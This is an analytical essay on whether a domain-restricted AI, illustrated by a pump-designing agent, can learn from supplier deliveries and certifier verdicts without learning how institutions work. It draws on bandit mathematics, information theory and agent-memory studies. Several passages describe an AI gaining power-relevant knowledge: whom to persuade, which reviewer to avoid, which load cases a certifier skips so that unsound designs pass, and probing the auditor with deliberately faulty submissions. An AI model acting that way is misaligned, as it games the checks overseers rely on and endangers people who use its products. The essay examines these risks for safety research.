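# Can a domain-restricted AI learn from organisations' feedback without learning how institutions work?

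## What is a domain-restricted AI, and why keep it ignorant of institutions?

A domain-restricted AI is a system whose developers deliberately give it knowledge of one technical field and withhold knowledge of people, institutions and itself. It might be superb at fluid mechanics and not know what a purchasing department is. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a few writers have argued that people could trust a very capable machine more readily if it understood little beyond the problem in front of it. Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how particular organisations behave: who decides, by what rules, what they check and what they enforce.

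Suppose a manufacturer has an AI that designs industrial pumps, orders the castings from suppliers A, B and C, and submits each finished design to a certifier, the outside body that must approve a pump before a customer can install it. The developers have taught the system hydraulics, metallurgy and stress analysis, but nothing about companies or regulators. After it starts work, B's castings arrive three weeks late and the certifier rejects a design. Can the system use those two events and still count as ignorant of institutions?

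### Where the idea comes from

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a 2015 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler considered a deliberately hard case in which AI systems can build systems more intelligent than themselves, nobody can read what those systems contain, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and nobody has fully solved how to control a superintelligent agent. He proposed separating a system's ability to learn from what it knows.

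"MDL" stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the shortest full specification of a thing. Drexler writes the central step as an operation:

`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

The initial AI rewrites itself, and the metric favours the smallest result that still passes a broad set of learning tests. Each candidate is taught before it is tested, so it needs no knowledge at the outset, and stored facts add to its size without improving its score. The result is a strong learner that knows very little. Developers can then teach each copy a single speciality, such as hypersonic aircraft design. Drexler uses the term "knowledge metering" for controlling which information a learning system receives.

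Metering works best on facts that nobody could derive from first principles. He points out that infants can learn any language, but no infant could guess the vocabulary of the one its parents speak. Supplier A's delivery habits are like vocabulary because they can't be derived from metallurgy. If the developers leave such facts out and watch the inputs, the AI should not learn them.

However, an AI also gets information from its tasks. Drexler warned that in some domains the tasks themselves carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world, and that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much can be inferred from everyday knowledge of the world. One of his remedies was checkpoint/restart, in which each task starts from the same saved state so that nothing learned in one task carries over to the next. He also sketched an engineering system quite similar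 to the pump designer, in which simulators and evaluators score candidate designs against physical criteria while a separate component talks to the users. That sketch has no suppliers shipping parts or certifiers making rulings, so it leaves open the case of feedback from organisations.

Four years later Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader case in a post called *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By human models they mean whatever in a system represents people's preferences and approval, or other aspects of how people think and behave. They wanted more practical work on advanced AI without such models, and explained that little existed because it is hard to define a useful task without drawing on what people want. Even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever set it. Their subject was human minds, whereas an institution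 also consists of written rules, budgets and habits that outlast whoever holds the job. Much of their argument still applies to institutions, because the certifier's verdict on a pump is the judgement of some engineers.

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, is narrower. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. But it could not help with work that requires thinking about people, and even if it reasoned only about its sandbox, it might still build other models that look beyond it. The proposal also depends on the problems being abstract, which excludes material such as purchase orders.

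### Whom to pay, persuade or avoid

One reason to withhold institutional knowledge from an AI is that the AI could use it to act in the world. Many AI safety researchers worry that capable agents will acquire power their designers never meant them to have, because power helps with almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls the knowledge this would take "strategic awareness". A planning system uses world models, which are information that lets it predict the results of its actions. It has strategic awareness when those models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also plans with a world model, but that model covers only the game of Go.

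Much of the knowledge a Go-playing AI would need to become strategically aware is about organisations. For the pump designer, it would include which manager at A can move an order up the queue and what persuades her, the invoice size below which nobody in accounts checks, and which reviewer at the certifier to avoid. A system could use all of this without malice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that runs a company's supply chain, where seeking power may simply be an effective way to do the job, whether or not the AI "wants" power as a person might.

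The same survey also describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get past them. The agents took control of the objects around them even though their environment had no institutions to know about. Withholding institutional knowledge therefore gives a planner fewer ways to gain control, but probably doesn't reduce its tendency to seek it.

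A shorter list may still be quite valuable. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. His argument is about skills more than facts, though the two are hard to separate for persuasion. He also gives the main counterargument, that strategic awareness is close to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, so businesses will have strong incentives to build systems that have it.

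### Weaker checks on the work

Knowing how institutions work can also weaken the evidence that an AI's work is good. An audit is independent if the AI could not have used knowledge of how the audit works to shape its result. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. If the AI has no model of the people who will judge the plan, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has one, the plan may look good to them partly because the AI used that model to shape it.

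In the pump business, the certifier does the auditing. An AI designer that has learned which load cases the certifier recalculates and which it takes on trust can produce pumps that pass whether or not they are sound. Approval would then be weaker evidence of soundness, even though the certifier had changed nothing. Ordinary pressure to get designs approved would be enough to cause this, even if the AI did not seek power or make long-range plans.

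Withholding knowledge is not the only possible response to either reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into intelligence (which includes knowledge), affordances for acting in the world, and goal-directedness. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", has no goals but keeps a rich world model that generates causal explanations of what it observes. The pump designer, by contrast, acts in the world by placing orders and filing designs, and its developers limit what it knows.

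Designers could also shorten the agent's horizon. A myopic agent acts only for the immediate result of its next action, and would have no use for a favour that supplier A might return next spring. But running a pump line is a long-term job, and Carlsmith argues that people and companies have long-term objectives and will want machines to carry out such jobs.

### What today's agents already know

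The domain-restricted AI is still only a proposal. Today's leading agents are general language models, and they contain a great deal of institutional knowledge before they do any work. Their developers train them on vast quantities of human writing, in which people explain procurement, quote safety standards and complain about late deliveries. Carlsmith judged that training on internet text is poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents that can plan and act across almost all the tasks humans perform. Narrow systems such as AlphaGo do exist, but AlphaGo does not do work that involves dealing with organisations, such as ordering castings.

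A general model tends to lack details about particular organisations. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that organisations own internal knowledge that never entered the training data of the model they deploy. That data may give the model a fair idea of how certifiers operate, but not of how a particular certifier treats a particular manufacturer. Feedback from the work can supply this detail. Applying evidence from general agents to a restricted system requires some care, because a general model interprets a rejected design using everything it has absorbed about regulators, while a restricted system would have only the rejection.

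### What comes back from the work, and where it stays

Task feedback consists of the results that come back from a system's own work, such as a late delivery or a rejected design. Tablan and colleagues divide it into two grades, outcome verdicts and corrections. An outcome verdict is a single bit, such as whether the customer accepted the solution or whether the compliance check passed. A correction also supplies the right answer after the fact, as an expert review or a policy ruling does. A rejection that includes the instruction "resubmit with a casing wall of twelve millimetres" is close to a correction.

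Their experiment gives some sense of how much a system can learn from a one-bit verdict. An agent dealt with simulated customers of a bank on 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. It received none of the bank's rules in advance, but in every condition it could search roughly 700 policy documents. In the memory conditions, it also wrote a short rule after each conversation, such as "when this happens, do that", and could look its rules up later. With only the one-bit verdict, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. With corrections, it rose to 2.6 times. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which sells agent memory, and the test conditions were favourable because the feedback was never wrong and the same tasks were repeated. Still, the experiment shows that one bit per job can be enough to change what an agent does next time.

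All this happened with the underlying model frozen. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, have a formula that makes clear why it could. In simplified form they write an agent's choice of action as

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

where *o* is what the agent currently observes, *m* is whatever it has retrieved from memory, *Q* is the task, and π is the fixed procedure that turns these into an action. Developers can leave π alone for years and the actions will still change, because *m* changes.

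The pump designer could keep a lesson about supplier B in three places:

- The current context, which is the text and data the model is working with during one task. If nobody saves it, it goes when the task ends, although a task that lasts for months gives it months to accumulate.
- Stored notes or a database, which the system consults in later tasks.
- The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

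Persistent memory is anything an AI learns in one task that is still available in later ones, whether it is stored in notes, databases or weights. The boundary between persistent memory and the current context is not sharp. Hu and colleagues treat short-term and long-term memory as different ways of using a single store, so there may be no separate long-term component for a developer to remove.

Stored notes have a great advantage, which is that a person can read them. They may contain only an outcome record, which lists what was tried and what happened without explaining why. For example, a record might show that A was on time in nineteen orders out of twenty and B in eleven. Notes may also contain a theory, such as that B runs late whenever a larger customer orders in the same week. They can also end up in tasks unrelated to the ones they came from. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual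 Learning* (2026) examines agents that turn feedback into written skills, and gives the example of a repair rule that was learned on one family of programming problems and later enters the prompts for unrelated ones through a shared memory. In the same way, a remark about castings could appear in the prompt while the system is preparing papers for the certifier.

Knowledge is harder to control in a model's weights than in an outside store. A model can recall what its weights hold without consulting any such store, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains. Developers can move knowledge into the weights by training a model to reproduce the answers it gives when it has certain instructions in front of it, and deleting those instructions afterwards would not undo the training. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that integrating stored information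 closely with a model's computation limits direct control over that information. Drexler has since come to favour outside stores, though for a different purpose. In *Large Knowledge Models*, an essay he updated in July 2025, he argues for keeping knowledge in distinct data objects that carry their sources and that people can add or remove without retraining anything. Those stores are meant to cover all public knowledge rather than a restricted domain, but they separate the learner from what it knows, much as he proposed in 2015.

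Even a lesson as simple as "supplier A delivers on time" causes a problem, wherever the pump designer stores it. The system needs the lesson, because without it the system will go on ordering from supplier B and shipping pumps late. But the lesson is also a fact about how a particular organisation behaves, which is the kind of knowledge the developers set out to withhold. Drexler was willing to let a restricted system accumulate some things from task to task, such as theorems, digital circuits and mechanical configurations. A better impeller would fit on that list, but a supplier's punctuality would not. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all, and a pump designer that stores one true fact about supplier A does neither.

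## What does a system gain by remembering which suppliers deliver and which designs pass?

An AI that designs pumps and remembers past deliveries can order from the suppliers that tend to be punctual. The multi-armed bandit problem is the easiest way to see how much this helps and how little memory it takes. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each play gives her some information about that machine and none about the others. She would like to stay with the machine that has paid best so far, but one she has barely tried may be better.

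Choosing a supplier is the same problem, if an order simply counts as on time or late. Suppose that after 42 orders the pump designer has this record:

| Supplier | On time | Late | Estimated on-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 19/22 ≈ 0.86 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 13/22 ≈ 0.59 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

C has a perfect record, but two orders are thin evidence, and the estimates allow for that. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every on-time rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first order. After *s* on-time deliveries and *f* late ones, Bayes' rule turns this into a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, whose mean is

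(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

In effect the prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each supplier's record.

On these estimates, a system that always ordered from A would receive about 86 of its next 100 orders on time. Under Drexler's checkpoint/restart, a system whose saved state held no delivery results would have no basis for choosing among the three suppliers. If it chose at random, it would receive about 73 on time, so in this example remembering delivery results gains roughly 13 more on-time deliveries per 100 orders.

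### When to try supplier C again

If C is really on time 95% of the time, a system that always orders from A may never find out, because A would have to be late four times in a row before its estimate fell below C's. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues simulated this "greedy" rule in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), using three options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. In some runs, the rule settled permanently on an inferior option because that option had done well in the first few tries and the rule then stopped trying the others.

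Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and was first meant for clinical trials, avoids this by adding some well-aimed randomness. For the pump designer it works as follows:

1. For each supplier, draw a random number from its beta distribution. Each draw is a plausible value for that supplier's true on-time rate.
2. Order from the supplier with the highest draw.
3. When the result arrives, add one to that supplier's on-time or late count.
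4. Go back to the first step for the next order.

A's draws cluster around 0.86, because twenty orders have narrowed down its rate. C's draws range much more widely. With two successes and no failures, C's draw falls below any value *x* with probability *x*³, so the chance that it beats A's draw is

P(θ_C > θ_A) = 1 − E[θ_A³] = 1 − (19 × 20 × 21) / (22 × 23 × 24) ≈ 0.34

B has the highest draw less than 1% of the time, so the next order goes to C about one time in three and otherwise almost always to A. If C gets the order and delivers on time, its chance of beating A the next time rises to 42%. If it delivers late, the chance drops to 11%. The system tries C while it has little data on it and quickly chooses it less often if it performs badly, without anyone having to schedule trials.

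The whole memory consists of six counts: 18, 2, 12, 8, 2 and 0. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the algorithm with one success counter and one failure counter per option, and bounds its regret, which is the expected number of successes lost compared with always choosing the best option. For *K* options and *T* choices, regret grows no faster than a constant times √(*KT* ln *T*). This is slower than *T*, so the average loss per order shrinks towards zero. The counts don't record who runs B or why its castings are late, and limiting a system's memory to such counts is one candidate safety measure.

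The same method can handle designs. The system could count how many cast casings and how many welded ones the certifier has passed and rejected. But two designs are rarely as alike as two orders for the same casting, so the counts have to be grouped by some feature that the designs share. Bandit algorithms can take such features into account, and Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter who hears the weather report before choosing a route. Accounting for features slows learning, however. If the pump designer split its delivery record by two order sizes and four seasons, it would have 24 combinations of supplier and circumstance, and 42 orders would provide an average of fewer than two for each.

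A uniform prior suits a system that knows nothing about companies, whereas an experienced buyer would start with some idea of how often foundries deliver late. Russo and colleagues found that a uniform prior led to slower learning and more regret than a prior that matched the range from which they had drawn the true success rates. A restricted system would therefore need extra trial orders. Its developers could reduce that number by giving it two starting numbers per supplier, taken from old purchase records, without explaining how suppliers work.

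Trying C also makes sense only to a system that cares about later orders, because C is the worse choice for today on current estimates and what the system learns from the trial helps only afterwards. A myopic agent would have no reason to try C, so its developers would have to build the randomness in. Deligiannis, Liberopoulos and Pandelis (2023), in *Managing supply chain risks with dual sourcing*, found a similar effect for order sizes. They studied a buyer who splits demand between a reliable and an unreliable supplier and doesn't know how much the suppliers can produce. A buyer who receives an order in full learns only that the supplier could make at least that much. In one case they solved exactly, the best policy orders more from the unreliable supplier, and less from the reliable one, than a myopic buyer would.

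### What the counts leave out

The calculation assumes that each result arrives before the next decision, that every supplier has a fixed on-time rate, and that one supplier's lateness is unrelated to another's, but none of these assumptions quite holds in real purchasing.

Castings may take six weeks to arrive, and the system places several more orders before it has the results of the earlier ones. If it logs an order only when the castings arrive, punctual deliveries enter the record before late ones, and every supplier looks somewhat better than it is. Thompson sampling handles the delay itself fairly well, because it makes a fresh draw for each order, which spreads the orders placed in the meantime over A and C. A crack that appears after a year in service is harder to handle, because the system must still have a record of which supplier's casting went into which pump.

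Suppliers also change. B may hire more staff, or A may take on a large new customer and fall behind. The usual remedy is to discount old results. One simple version ignores everything older than a fixed number of orders. Another, which Russo and colleagues describe, shrinks the beta parameters a little with every new order and pulls them back towards the prior. With a uniform prior, the update for the supplier that has just delivered is

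α ← (1 − γ)α + γ + *r*

β ← (1 − γ)β + γ + (1 − *r*)

where α and β are the two parameters, *r* is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, and γ sets the speed of forgetting. The other suppliers get the same update without the terms in *r*. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the next ten orders all go elsewhere. B's parameters fall from 13 and 9 to about 5.2 and 3.8. Its estimated rate hardly moves, from 0.59 to 0.58, but the estimate now carries the weight of seven orders instead of twenty. B's draws spread out, and sooner or later one of them wins B a trial order, which is how the system would discover that B had improved.

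*On Analyzing the Conditions for Stability of Opportunistic Supply Chains* (2026) uses the same idea in a simulated network of companies, each of which keeps a running score of its partners' reliability, giving old transactions less and less weight. A system that discounts old results must also keep experimenting, and when success rates drift, no algorithm is guaranteed to reduce its losses to zero.

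Shared causes are a more awkward problem, because six counts cannot represent them. Suppose that A and C both ship through the same port and a strike closes it for a month. The system marks both suppliers down, as though each had failed independently. It will also misjudge how much splitting an order between them reduces the risk of delay. On the estimates above, both would be late about 3 times in 100 if their delays were independent, but nearly 14 times in 100 if C were late whenever A was. A table of which suppliers were late in the same week would reveal the pattern. It would be larger than the six counts but would still record only outcomes.

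Suppliers, unlike slot machines, may react to the buyer. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) points to bandit research in which the options are strategic agents with their own interests, so a learning algorithm has to account for their incentives. A new supplier might take special care with its first few orders because it knows buyers will judge it on them. Even without strategy, a supplier's reliability can depend on who is ordering. *Enhancing the Benefits of Dual Sourcing with Upstream Visibility* criticises the usual assumption of a single buyer whose orders don't affect the supplier's reliability, and considers many buyers who learn about the same two suppliers. If every pump maker learns that supplier A is punctual and orders from it, A may start delivering late.

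### A simulated year of running a shop

A purchasing bandit makes one kind of decision, whereas a business makes many that affect one another. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had language models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. It resembles Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine business, but it has far more products and tracks each order individually. The models could choose from 98,843 products and 36,576 suppliers. These, and a year of real demand for each product, came from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace owned by Alibaba. Each shop started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000, and could list up to 50 products. It held no stock, so when a customer ordered something, the shop bought it from the supplier at that day's price.

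The agents could look up a supplier's public rating, years in business and current dispatch time. The simulator hid the risks that mattered most, which were the probabilities that a product would ship late, change in price, disappear from the supplier's list or end in a refund or a bad review. An agent could learn about these only from results, which came at different speeds. It could see a price change as soon as it looked, but a bad review could come up to a week after delivery, when the agent might already have sold many more of the same item.

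Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two frameworks (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. The simpler framework, ReAct, gave a model little beyond the 26 tools for running the shop. The other, Hermes, added memory that persists across sessions, "skills" (written procedures that the agent can create and revise), planning tools and the ability to run code.

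Three people with no e-commerce experience also ran a shop each and finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human mean. Across the eight models, final assets were 53.3% higher in Hermes than in ReAct.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 53.3% average gain came from memory. Hermes also added planning and code execution, and GPT-5.6 Sol, for one, used code to price its whole opening range. ReAct already had some memory, a document that the agent could read and rewrite throughout the year. The average also depends heavily on Qwen3.7-Max, which gained 187.8% from the change of framework and whose three runs in Hermes varied widely. The other seven models gained about 36% on average, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, did slightly worse in Hermes.

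The researchers also wrote a much simpler program that ran the shop by fixed rules. Once a day, it removed any product that had gone seven days without a sale or whose supplier had changed its price, withdrawn it or delayed shipment, and filled the gaps using keywords from a daily market report. It needed only the current state of each product and about a week of sales. It finished with 24,480 yuan, ahead of four of the eight models in ReAct and two of the eight in Hermes. Its orders went wrong 18% of the time, more often than nearly every model's, but it kept all 50 listings full for the whole year, which many of the models did not.

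The human results also indicate that knowing which products and suppliers cause trouble, though useful, was not the main difference between good and mediocre shopkeepers in this simulation. Problems affected 12.5% of the humans' orders, against 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes, yet the humans finished with about four times as much money. They handled nearly three times as many orders, followed the seasons more closely and never stopped paying attention to the shop.

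In representative runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 used delayed results to trace bad outcomes to the product responsible, then replaced it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected listings unchanged after customers had demanded refunds. When a popular product caused trouble, the human players removed it and then searched for a similar one to keep the customers.

Memory could also do lasting damage. In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, although each product in the simulator had its own demand. The agent kept following its rule, and the shop shrank from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. It noticed the mistake only when day 285 had passed and the shop was still open.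 There was no such obvious evidence against the rule about weak products, but comparing each product's sales before and after the removals might have shown that it was wrong.

### When remembered lessons help

Testing the effect of memory requires two versions of an agent that differ only in memory. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. Five models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with pretend money at live market prices between 13 April and 13 May 2026. Each model had two accounts of $10,000 and made decisions every four hours. In one account it could store lessons and look them up for later decisions, and in the other it couldn't. The table gives the return for the month and the "tail loss", the average return over the worst 5% of time intervals.

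| Model | Return with memory | Return without | Tail loss with memory | Tail loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1.99% | +3.45% | −0.28% | −0.41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.78% | −0.12% | −0.05% | −0.45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +2.14% | +3.46% | −0.61% | −0.66% |
| Grok-4.20 | +0.84% | −2.07% | −0.27% | −1.10% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.33% | +6.83% | −0.32% | −0.70% |

All five models had smaller tail losses with memory, but only DeepSeek and Grok had higher returns. The average return was about 1.4% with memory and 2.3% without.

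Many of the stored lessons were warnings, which helps explain this pattern. In early May, DeepSeek's account with memory twice retrieved a rule against buying while trading volume was very low, and left $9,330 in cash untouched. Its account without memory held several cryptocurrencies through the same days and did worse. Qwen3-Max had stored similar advice about holding existing positions and taking profits early. When the cryptocurrency Solana began to climb, its account without memory bought it, while the account with memory stayed out.

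An account held mostly in cash will have small losses however well the agent reasons, so some of the improvement may come from trading less. Each model also had only one pair of accounts in a single month, so luck could explain much of the difference in returns. The finding that stored lessons made agents more cautious seems better supported than any estimate of how much the lessons helped.

The number of lessons a model stored was a poor guide to how useful they were. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times in the month but stored only one lesson, which was not to chase prices already near a recent high. Gemini stored 93 lessons. The AI judges rated the quality of those lessons highly but gave Gemini the lowest marks of the five models for how it used them.

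### Keeping records or keeping rules

The shop that shrank to three listings and the trader that missed a rally were each following a rule it had drawn from experience and kept. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether agents should keep such rules. They used three open-weight models and text-based tasks covering household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks.

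Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, agents without stored experience succeeded about 41% of the time. Agents that stored only rules and summaries they had inferred reached 49.0%, those that stored only records of their actions and the results reached 53.5%, and those that stored both reached 49.3%. Every form of memory helped on average, but adding rules and summaries to the records lowered the success rate.

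The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records but not the rules. Before a task, the agent retrieved records of similar tasks and either used them as they were or wrote itself advice based on them, which the system deleted after the task. In a direct comparison, storing the advice for later use lowered success in all four settings tested. The drop was largest for the weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, whose success on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7%.

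Wang and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call error reproduction. A mistaken rule shapes the agent's actions, those actions go into its records, and the agent may infer the same rule again when it later draws lessons from the records. Deleting the rule is then not enough, because its effects are still in the records. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that storing rules did harm. Rules descended from ones associated with poor results were more likely to be associated with poor results themselves, but hard tasks could produce the same correlation.

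Rules can help an agent that can tell which ones are correct. In a small test on 30 tasks, a model succeeded 23% of the time without written skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. But when the researchers had another model vet each shopping rule before storage, the results were mixed. Vetting raised the success of agents that stored only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding vetted rules to the best design cut its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

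The best design also used a bandit to choose between using old records directly and turning them into one of three kinds of advice. The agent logged which approach it used on each task and how well it worked, then favoured approaches that had done well or that it had seldom tried. Discounting old entries helped when it was very light. With one model on household chores, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time when old entries lost 0.2% of their weight at each step, 88.7% when they lost none, and 87.3% when they lost 1%.

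These results favour evidence over stored conclusions, but they don't show that six counts would be enough. The records in this experiment were full transcripts of the agent's actions and the responses it received. For a pump designer, the equivalent would be the complete correspondence with each supplier and every comment the certifier wrote on a drawing.

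## How much about an institution can be inferred from outcomes, and what does memory add?

An AI pump designer that kept every comment from its certifier would learn a lot about the certifier. It would learn less from verdicts alone, and we can work out how much less with a little information theory.

### What one verdict can carry

The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a design has a probability *p* of passing, the verdict supplies on average

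*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the design is as likely to fail as to pass. For a manufacturer whose designs pass 90% of the time, it is only 0.47. An expected pass supplies 0.15 bits and a surprising rejection 3.3.

A system can learn a lot from a few bits if it can choose what to submit. Suppose the certifier has an unpublished minimum thickness for casing walls, somewhere between 8 and 16 millimetres, and applies it without error. The system submits a wall of 12 millimetres. If that fails, the minimum is higher, and the system tries 14. If 14 passes, it tries 13. Each submission halves the remaining range, so ten submissions reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original width, which here is less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

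Ordinary work is far less informative, because manufacturers choose wall thicknesses to suit the pump. If *n* submissions fall at random across the range, the expected width of the remaining range is 2/(*n* + 2) of the original. Ten random submissions would leave about a sixth of the range, and matching the ten well-chosen ones would take about 2,000. Certifier mistakes also slow the search. If one verdict in ten is wrong, even a well-chosen submission provides at most 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, so the search would need about 19 submissions instead of ten.

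The gap between ten and 2,000 suggests that a system's freedom to experiment matters more than the number of verdicts it receives. The pump designer needs some of that freedom to do its job, since the occasional trial order to supplier C is also an experiment.

### What builds up over months and across sites

Many facts about institutions are rates, and rates take longer to learn than fixed limits. Suppose one of the certifier's inspectors passes 80% of designs and another passes 70% of similar ones. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed from each inspector to detect the difference:

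*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

A site that submits 20 designs a year, ten to each inspector, would need 29 years. In any one year, it would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. If a thousand such sites dealt with these two inspectors and used the same AI system with a shared memory, the system would collect the 580 decisions in about eleven days. After a year it would have 10,000 decisions per inspector and could detect a difference of less than two percentage points.

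Waiting for one site to collect more decisions is a poor substitute for pooling decisions across sites, because institutions change. If inspectors move to new posts every five years, a single site will never collect enough decisions about any one inspector, however good its memory is.

Pooling works only if the sites have something in common. If each of the thousand sites dealt with different inspectors, the system could learn little about any one of them from the shared record. It could still learn whether inspectors in general are more lenient at the end of the quarter, or less likely to query a design that resembles an approved one. Such knowledge might be more worrying than a fact about one inspector, because it would also apply to inspectors the system had never dealt with.

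The figure of 290 is a guide to when an analyst should believe in the difference between the inspectors, but a system optimised only for approvals can start to benefit from it much earlier. After one year at one site, with ten decisions from each inspector, the more lenient inspector will have the better record 60% of the time, the same record 18% of the time and a worse one 22% of the time. If the system could choose its inspector and picked the one with the better record, breaking ties at random, it would pick the lenient one about 69% of the time.

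Counts are easy to pool, but written notes help only if the agent finds the relevant ones and acts on them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a record given to an agent may not change what it does. A system could therefore store correspondence from a thousand sites without learning anything more about the certifier.

### Joining one record to another

Memory also lets a system combine records from different tasks. Suppose the certifier has two reviewers, J and K, who each see equal numbers of cast and welded casings and pass them at these rates:

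| | Reviewer J | Reviewer K | Both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast casing | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Welded casing | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both casings | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The design task logs casing types and verdicts, and the correspondence task logs reviewers and verdicts. The pass rate is 70% for both casing types in the design log and for both reviewers in the correspondence log. Ten thousand more entries in either log would not change that. But if the system matches the two logs by job number, it needs only about 17 casings of each type per reviewer to detect that reviewer J prefers cast casings and reviewer K prefers welded ones.

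Developers who inspected the two logs separately would learn nothing about the reviewers' preferences. Those preferences can be inferred only by combining the logs, which the AI cannot do if every task starts from the same saved state and nobody supplies both logs to a single task.

Joining records also produces false patterns. Twenty recorded features form 190 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten of them even if none had any real effect. A system that searches its memory for patterns may therefore learn false rules about the certifier along with true ones, just as one of the simulated shopkeepers learned a false rule about weak products.

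### What more results cannot settle

Very different institutions can produce exactly the same outcomes. Let *b* be the share of submitted designs that contain an error, and *c* the share that the certifier recalculates. Suppose that recalculating always exposes an error and that the certifier passes everything else. Then

P(rejection) = *b* × *c*

A certifier would reject 20% of designs if it recalculated every design and the manufacturer made errors in a fifth of them. It would also reject 20% if it recalculated only a quarter of the designs and the manufacturer made errors in four-fifths of them. More verdicts would measure the 20% more precisely but would not separate *b* from *c*. Statisticians say that *b* and *c* are not identifiable from these data.

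*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states a general limit of this kind. It defines a reliability ceiling

*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the right answer, *X* is the input, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its design or size. A more intelligent pump designer would get no further with bare verdicts than a simple one that had already used all the information in them.

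However, the system might be able to get better data. If it submits designs that it knows to be faulty, *b* is 1 for those designs and their rejection rate equals *c*. A system could run this test by accident, for example by trying thinner walls to save metal. It can also combine the rejection records with those of a warranty department that never dealt with the certifier. Suppose that every error the certifier misses leads to a warranty claim, and that 5% of submitted designs result in one. Then *b* × *c* = 0.20 and *b* × (1 − *c*) = 0.05, which gives *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.8, the rate at which the certifier checks.

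Another kind of limit is that some knowledge, such as a vocabulary, cannot be guessed. Drexler extends this point to most of the content of academic fields such as biology, because it depends on accidents of history. Likewise, a system that knows only hydraulics cannot deduce that a certifier's office in a particular city closes its books in March.

This limit holds for unrelated data, but verdicts reflect the certifier's rules, much as overheard sentences reflect a vocabulary. Drexler explains that infants can learn from such sentences because they start with strong expectations about the abstract structure of language, though almost none about its content. He expects a distilled learner to keep something like the formal sciences, which include statistics and therefore methods for inspecting a sample from a batch. Such a learner might have a good abstract idea of how an inspector could work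 before it had any evidence that inspectors exist.

### How prior knowledge reduces the evidence needed

The search for the minimum wall thickness took ten submissions because the system treated every value between 8 and 16 millimetres as possible. A model trained on some engineering standards might predict that the limit is a whole number of millimetres. If it is one of the eight whole numbers from 9 to 16, three submissions are enough to find it.

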